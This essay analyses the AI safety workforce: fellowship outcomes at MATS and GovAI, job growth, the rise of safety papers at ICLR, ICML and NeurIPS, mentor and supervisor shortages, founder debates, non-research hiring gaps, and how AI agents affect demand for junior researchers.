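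LinkedIn data has a similar bias. For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Chris Clay collected LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. Clay used AI tools to extract the data and decided case by case who was working in AI safety, without a formal definition. The sample also includes people who were still fellows. Clay calls the 80 percent figure "directional".

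Clay found profiles for 218 MATS alumni, about half the total. One commenter suspected that many of the missing alumni had left AI and no longer thought the fellowship worth listing, though some senior researchers may have removed it to avoid unwanted messages. At least 40 percent of all alumni are in the field if the profiles cover half of them, or at least 27 percent if they cover a third.

A more recent MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, is even harder to use. MATS received responses from 123 people, about 28 percent of its alumni, and warns that engaged and successful people were more likely to reply. Its breakdown by cohort covers 106 of the respondents. Of the 18 in the latest group, 94 percent are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and 100 percent at a frontier lab, so the categories must overlap. A third of the 106 came from the summer 2025 program, and some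 were probably still fellows when they answered.

In the survey, the most common answer about how MATS helped was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions. A stronger résumé got 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. Better skills let a person do work they couldn't do before, while a résumé or a reference may only help one candidate get a job that another equally good candidate would have taken. Alumni outcomes look the same in both cases, but the field gains much less in the second.

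None of these programs compares its alumni with similar people who didn't take part. Fellows were already interested enough to apply, and 30 percent of respondents to the 2024 MATS survey said they would have come without any stipend. Many might have entered the field anyway. But one respondent wrote that the evaluation company Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS", and an organisation like that creates jobs for other people.

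MATS could make a rough comparison between its summer 2026 fellows and the 63 people on the waiting list. If the same share of each group were working in AI safety a year later, the program would seem to have little effect on who enters the field. But some people on the waiting list will have joined other fellowships, so the comparison would measure what MATS adds over the alternatives, not the effect of fellowships in general.

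### Graduates and jobs

If 2,000 people finished fellowships in a year and 80 percent stayed in AI safety, there would be 1,600 entrants. A field of 1,100 FTEs that grows 25 percent a year adds only 275 jobs, so there would be almost six entrants for each new job.

The largest correction is for part-time programs. SPAR's mentees probably account for about 1,000 of the 2,000. The 80 percent figure comes from programs that Clay chose because they could lead directly to a job, and there is little reason to expect the same of SPAR.

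Some people do more than one fellowship. In Clay's sample, 12.4 percent had done another one before and 11.1 percent did one afterwards. Later fellowships were especially common among ERA alumni, 20.2 percent of whom did one, compared with 6.9 percent of MATS alumni. A commenter adds that about 10 percent of each MATS cohort had been in MATS before. The true overlap is probably larger because LinkedIn profiles have gaps.

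Others stay in the field without taking a job that McAleese would have counted. In the 2024 MATS survey, independent researchers made up 29 of the 78 percentage points, or 37 percent of those who stayed. The following table applies these corrections in turn, with 80 percent retention in one column and GovAI's stricter 60 percent in the other:

| | 80% stay | 60% stay |
|---|---|---|
| People finishing fellowships | 2,000 | 2,000 |
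| Without SPAR | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Without people who had done another fellowship | 880 | 880 |
| Stay in the field | 700 | 530 |
| Take a job at an organisation | 440 | 330 |

Every 10 percent of SPAR mentees who took a job in the field would add another 100 people. The last row is the least certain because the share of independent researchers is based on people who finished MATS by summer 2023, and that share may have changed since.

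The number of new jobs could also be much larger than 275:

| Actual size of the field in 2025 | Jobs added at 25% growth | Jobs added at 40% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 275 | 440 |
| 1,650 (count 50% too low) | 410 | 660 |
| 2,200 (count 100% too low) | 550 | 880 |

These are net increases, so they don't count hiring to replace people who leave. If 10 percent left each year, a field of 1,100 would have another 110 vacancies, for a total of 385. That is within the range of 330 to 440 graduates looking for jobs, even without assuming an undercount or faster growth.

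Growth may well have been faster in 2026. Kidd said in January that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that the nonprofit FAR AI was doubling. If all the technical safety researchers McAleese counted at Anthropic were on teams growing that fast, Anthropic would add 80 people in a year, and FAR AI would add 15. GovAI grew from about 30 full-time staff to 40 in 2025, with six more due to start in January 2026. However, people tend to mention the organisations that are growing, and others shrank or closed.

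Timing also makes the comparison less direct. About three-quarters of MATS fellows continue into an extension of six months or more, so many who finished the main program in August 2026 won't need a job until 2027. Some of the people taking jobs in 2026 came from the smaller cohorts of 2025.

The figures therefore don't imply that most fellows failed to find work. But the corrections don't prove that the field has room for everyone. Some people may go back to university, live on a grant or start a second fellowship because no organisation made them an offer. Leaving them out of the calculation brings the two totals closer together, but it also hides part of any shortage of jobs. Organisations also hire experienced people from elsewhere, so fellowship graduates don't fill every vacancy.

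Clay's sample is a separate check on McAleese's count and suggests it is too low. If the 647 people are a third to a half of all alumni, the nine fellowships had about 1,300 to 1,950 alumni in 2025. At 80 percent retention, 1,000 to 1,550 of them were in AI safety, which is at least about as many people as McAleese counted in the entire field. The field also includes many people who never did one of these fellowships.

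Lower retention among the missing alumni doesn't fully explain the conflict between Clay's and McAleese's figures. Even if only 40 percent of them stayed, about 780 to 1,030 alumni would be in the field. Some of the conflict arises because Clay could count current fellows, students and independent researchers, while McAleese mostly didn't. The rest probably comes from organisations and staff missing from McAleese's lists.

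### Safety papers at machine-learning conferences

Research papers provide a measure of the field's growth that doesn't depend on programs or employers. With a small grant from BlueDot, a team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). The model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers as AI safety.

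| Conference year | Papers on safety | Safety as a share of the total | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers at these conferences rose most steeply in 2024, to 3.7 times the previous year's total. Submissions close months before the conferences meet, so researchers wrote nearly all of those papers before the first reasoning model came out. MATS and GovAI applications also grew fastest around that time.

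Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers rose 15.5-fold, while McAleese's estimate of technical FTEs only doubled. Part of the difference arose because the conferences accepted about 2.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If safety's share of accepted papers had stayed constant, the number of safety papers would have risen from 48 to about 118. The remaining sixfold increase came from growth in that share.

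Most of that growth happened outside the organisations covered by lists like McAleese's. The team searched the papers for links to known safety organisations, programs and funders, and had a model check each match. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with available text (16 percent) in 2026. The search missed an estimated 10 percent of affiliations, far too few to change that conclusion.

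More fellowship places can produce more safety papers even if hiring stays the same, because a fellow can finish a paper without having a safety job. Professors and doctoral students can also start writing about safety without anyone creating a new job. MATS led 48 of the papers, more than any other organisation the team tracked, partly because the team credited a fellowship program even when it appeared only in the acknowledgements.

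The classification may exaggerate the growth. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, accounts for 657 of the safety papers and can be hard to distinguish from ordinary explainability research. The model also classified papers from their titles and abstracts alone, and researchers may mention safety in abstracts more often now that the topic is popular. But the count leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. It includes only nine papers on AI control, a major line of work at Redwood and MATS.

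Even so, McAleese seems to have missed many academics. In 2026, 804 of the safety papers had no link to a tracked organisation. If each had one main author who worked mostly on safety, and those authors averaged two papers a year, there would be about 400 of them. Some may belong to the university groups that McAleese did count. Many of the others are probably doctoral students, and a GovAI fellow who joined them would count as having gone into graduate education instead of AI governance.

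## What hiring managers and program directors say limits intake

AI safety employers say they can't take on many junior researchers because they have too few senior ones to supervise them. The fullest account comes from John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last quarter of 2025.

Teichman doesn't name the interviewees' organisations. He relied on MATS's knowledge of the field to choose interviewees from AI companies, think tanks, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, government bodies and funders. Most of the interviews concerned technical work. He calls his report a synthesis of impressions and rarely gives counts, so readers can't tell how many interviewees complained about supervision.

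According to Teichman, a senior researcher can mentor only a few people before quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who need very little supervision, which usually means experienced researchers who can set their own agenda. Junior candidates have to show they can already work in much the same way. Employers are most convinced by having worked with a candidate or by a strong reference from a trusted colleague, and they give less weight to credentials, interviews and publications.

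Fellowships provide this kind of evidence, but employers disagreed about how to improve them. Some found three-month projects too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people.

Internal headcount rules also limited intake, stopping some larger organisations that had the capacity to grow. AI companies need people to build safety methods into their products without making the models worse at other tasks, but they mostly give these jobs to engineers they already employ. Outside fellowships can't teach the work because it depends on the companies' own systems.

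### How growth uses up supervisors

A junior researcher needs someone to help choose a problem, notice when an experiment is going wrong and judge the results. Few people have enough experience to do this well. When their employer grows, they also have to interview candidates, plan new projects and manage new colleagues, so they are busiest when the most juniors need their help. Those juniors take years to become supervisors themselves.

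In a simple model, the share of people who can supervise others depends strongly on how fast the field grows. Suppose everyone joins as a beginner, nobody leaves, and people can supervise after four years. If the field grows by a fraction *g* each year, that share is 1 ÷ (1 + *g*)⁴.

| Growth per year | Share who can supervise | Juniors per supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 41% | 1.4 |
| 40% | 26% | 2.8 |
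| 100% | 6% | 15 |

The first two rates are the estimates for the whole field, and the third is what Kidd reported for FAR AI. At the field's average rate, supervision would be manageable if most experienced people were willing and able to do it. It becomes a severe problem in organisations that double every year. They can hire experienced people, but hiring from another safety organisation leaves that one short of supervisors, and people from outside the field have to learn it first.

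### Are mentors scarce, or only good ones?

MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27 percent for winter 2026, so it doesn't lack people willing to mentor. Kidd reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* that mentor applications are growing by a factor of 1.5 each year.

The acceptance rate for MATS mentors could have nearly halved simply because more people applied for the same number of positions. MATS had 57 mentors in summer 2025, from 115 applications. If it took the same number for winter 2026, an acceptance rate of 27 percent would imply about 210 applications. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that most applicants were unsuitable.

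People also disagree about what makes a good mentor. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one person complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. Kidd replied that this referred to two people who both did important research, but that the decision had drawn on feedback from past fellows and advice from a selection committee that included experts in their field. The critic confirmed that these were the two mentors and praised MATS as exceptionally well run, but didn't think deferring to a committee was a good excuse. Someone who shares the critic's research priorities will think good mentors are much scarcer than MATS does.

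MATS has a surplus of mentors while Teichman's employers are short of supervisors, probably because mentoring a fellow takes much less time than managing an employee. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, which describes a track for people starting new projects, gives some typical commitments. One mentor offers at least two half-hour meetings a week, another about an hour a week, and a third 45 minutes every two weeks. MATS staff provide further support, and the main program ends after 10 or 12 weeks, whereas an employer may have to supervise a junior for years. A researcher can easily have time for a fellow but not for a new hire, so a program can keep adding places without making it any easier for its graduates to find jobs.

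### Are founders the real limit?

Kidd thinks the field's main constraint is a shortage of founders and training programs. He notes that applications from mentors grow 1.5-fold a year, and those from fellows even faster, while the number of researchers in the field grows only 1.25-fold. He wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, and believes this will take new organisations, not just more hiring at existing ones.

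If the field grew 25 percent a year, it would be six times larger after eight years. Growing tenfold in that time requires 33 percent a year, and growing a hundredfold requires 78 percent. But McAleese's two headcounts suggest the field is growing 40 percent a year. At that rate, it would be about 15 times larger after eight years and would reach the lower end of Kidd's target without speeding up.

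Kidd gives several reasons for the shortage. Research usually brings more status than founding an organisation, and often more pay. The people most worried about AI tend to be cautious, while founding rewards risk-taking. Some funders have also deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations. Kidd acknowledges that he has a conflict of interest because he heads a training program, and that he has less evidence than he would like.

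Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, agrees that the field needs more good founders but doesn't think anyone should loudly encourage junior people to become founders. Founders constantly face hard strategic questions with no mentor to defer to, and they may never get clear feedback when they are wrong. Nanda therefore thinks founders who judge these questions badly will probably build mediocre organisations. He generally recommends working in the field first, and he struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one very experienced co-founder.

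Kidd replied that people learn to found organisations by doing it, much as they learn research. Nanda had published relatively little and not mentored much when Kidd first approached him about mentoring, but he became one of the field's most effective mentors. Kidd also said he hadn't been writing mainly for juniors, and suggested pairing technical people with people strong in operations.

Apollo Research suggests that a founder doesn't need many years in AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn started it in 2023, after doing some safety research on the side in 2022 and then taking part in MATS, so he was not a complete newcomer. Its chief operating officer, who joined soon afterwards, was very experienced, but apparently not in AI safety. Apollo is only one success, though, and nobody seems to have counted the similar attempts that failed.

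New organisations could also send people in the wrong direction. One commenter helped with recruiting workshops from 2018 to 2020. The workshops' clearest effect on any participant was that someone left a job outside machine learning to work at OpenAI on making AI more capable. Another critic, who hires for Lightcone, points out that anyone who only wants a larger field could join a big employer such as Anthropic and help it hire, but thinks the results would often be bad.

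In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the grantmaker Asya Bergal makes a version of Kidd's argument that partly avoids Nanda's objection. She thinks many of the people now joining places like Redwood, GovAI and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help lead organisations that bring talent into the field, and achieve more that way. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, says that anyone with this ability should strongly consider it, but he doesn't know how many people have it. Those who do may also be the most likely to become good supervisors, so existing teams could have fewer supervisors if they left.

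### Shortages outside research

Employers also struggle to fill jobs that involve little or no research. In an 80,000 Hours survey, leaders of AI safety organisations said they found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*).

In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, Topaz (2026) argues that the shortage of program managers, operations staff and organisational leaders is now the field's tightest constraint. Research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies may get hundreds of applications, but often five or fewer come from people who meet the core requirements. Topaz counts about seven fellowships for work outside research, with roughly 300 fellows a year. The essay also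 promotes the Generator Residency, a new program that trains such people.

Views were more mixed in an independent set of interviews. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* draws on seven interviews and one written response, mostly from people at governance or field-building organisations. Several interviewees said there were plenty of motivated juniors but too few senior people with years of experience in management, operations or policy. One leader of a small research organisation reported no current difficulty hiring, having filled the last operations job through a referral.

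Referrals were also the most common way to hire, so employers may be missing some of the senior people they want. The same team spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field for a follow-up, *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* Thirteen, with an average of 15 years' experience, described the move as their most complicated career change.

In policy, Teichman found that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, including which agencies exist and how Congress differs from the executive branch. Much of this knowledge comes only from working in or near government, so he recommends placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Barnes reports that one to three years of policy experience is plenty, but a three-month research fellowship provides neither that much experience nor work in or near government.

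The shortage of grantmakers, who decide which projects get philanthropic money, is harder to assess. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people do this work worldwide, though he spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. While at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw promising proposals wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to investigate them. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog, 2026) writes that Coefficient Giving routinely hires fewer grantmakers than it planned to and had just extended an application deadline because too few people had applied.

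The writer Scott Alexander objected that organisations plead for more people, thousands of clever ones apply, and the organisations then reject them all. He also named five groups that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why finding good grants was supposed to be so hard. Muehlhauser replied that recent graduates often do well as grantmakers, but that his team can take only so many before it needs more experienced managers. Teichman found the same limit in research. Another commenter calculated that there were about 28 full-time AI safety workers per grantmaker, which doesn't sound like a shortage. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that much of the work is finding founders and creating new organisations, not reviewing existing ones. The number of grantmakers needed therefore depends largely on how actively funders want to shape the field.

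Programs have responded with new tracks:

| Program | For whom | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI Applied Track, summer 2026 | People with experience in communications, policy, operations, fundraising or management | A three-month project outside traditional research |
| Generator Residency, summer 2026 | 15–30 generalists | A three-month project of their own, such as a conference or a recruiting service |
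| MATS Founding and Field-Building, from autumn 2026 | Prospective founders, managers and generalists | Launch a project in 10–12 weeks, with a possible extension |
| MATS Residency, from early 2027 | Up to 30 experienced researchers a year | 6–24 months of independent work |

GovAI describes its track as a response to rising demand for staff who don't do research. Like several of the new options, it is meant for people who have useful experience but lack knowledge of the field. One mentor in MATS's founding track, for example, asks for a record such as five years at a top consultancy or experience running a research fellowship. The MATS Residency has a track for professors and senior industry researchers who want to move into AI safety, and another for researchers founding an organisation. These programs address the shortage of experienced people more directly than additional places for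 beginners would, because their graduates could soon manage others. But they are small and very new. The first founding cohort was due to finish on 4 December 2026, so it is too early to know how many of its projects will last.

### Do AI agents reduce the need for juniors?

AI agents can already do much of the coding and routine experimental work that employers used to give to junior researchers. Some teams at AI companies told Teichman their way of working had completely changed in three years. He found that senior engineers got much more out of the tools than junior engineers did, because they noticed and corrected badly designed AI code. Junior engineers often accepted the code uncritically, and someone had to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years.

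A senior researcher with a spare hour can now either teach a junior researcher or direct several AI agents, and the agents may well produce more that week. Only the junior researcher can become another senior researcher, but by then they may work for a competitor. Employers therefore have a reason to train fewer people than would be best for the field. This is a good argument for philanthropic funding of fellowships, although such funding doesn't help graduates if no one wants to hire them.

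In their 2026 job advertisements, AI safety organisations mostly sought experienced candidates. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. About four of the jobs (6 percent) were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46 percent had explicitly senior titles. Eleven advertisements specified a minimum amount of experience, with a median of four years. Anthropic had a similar share of early-career openings, though most of its jobs aren't in safety.

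These figures probably make entry look somewhat harder than it is, since most of the remaining titles didn't indicate seniority and some of those jobs may be open to juniors. But many senior jobs are never advertised publicly, which would bias the count the other way. More importantly, one day's advertisements can't show whether demand for juniors has fallen.

Employers preferred experienced people even before agents became widespread. MATS's earlier report, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (May 2024), drew on 31 interviews. It divided researchers into Iterators, who run experiments within an established line of research; Connectors, who create new lines of research; and Amplifiers, who manage and communicate. AI companies wanted experienced Iterators, and small safety organisations wanted Iterators with at least some experience.

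By late 2025, employers still mostly wanted Iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. He told a commenter that some AI companies were already looking for people who combined both roles, or for Iterators with exceptional judgement about what to study. He also said that MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up. Agents have probably strengthened employers' existing preference for experienced people, but there is only weak evidence that they have already reduced junior hiring in AI safety.

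In the discussion of Bergal's essay, one person argued that juniors can also benefit from AI models by using them to make up for what they don't know. Another replied that people who know too little about AI safety will end up merely managing agents, a job another agent could soon do. If both are right, a course that teaches people to choose good problems will keep its value longer than one that teaches them to code.

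### How far to trust the testimony

Respondents in the interviews and surveys largely agree that experienced people are scarce, but the studies are less independent than they look. Teichman's 23 interviews, the 38 responses to the 80,000 Hours survey and the interviews in the generalist study probably cover some of the same organisations, since there are few employers to ask. Coefficient Giving also funds MATS, BlueDot, GovAI and 80,000 Hours, so the same ideas about what the field needs can easily spread among them.

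Many of these organisations also benefit from the conclusion that the field needs more training. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers want people with a strong record who can lead projects independently, then recommends BlueDot's own 30-hour course as the way to start. The course may teach an experienced engineer the background they lack, but a beginner who takes it will still lack years of experience. Teichman's report ends with an appeal for donations to MATS, and Muehlhauser's essay is a job advertisement.

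MATS runs fellowships of 10 to 12 weeks, so it has little to gain from reporting that three months is often too short to judge a researcher, or that employers expect to need fewer juniors. That makes both of these findings by Teichman more credible. Muehlhauser's statement that his team closes hiring rounds with fewer people than planned is stronger evidence than a general complaint about talent, because it describes what happened.

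Employers have their own reason to blame a lack of suitable candidates, because they may otherwise have to admit that they pay too little. BlueDot notes that most of them have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries at large technology companies. Some of the senior people they want may be working elsewhere for much more money. More places for beginners wouldn't fix that, and the best graduates might leave for the same better-paid jobs once they were experienced enough to supervise others.
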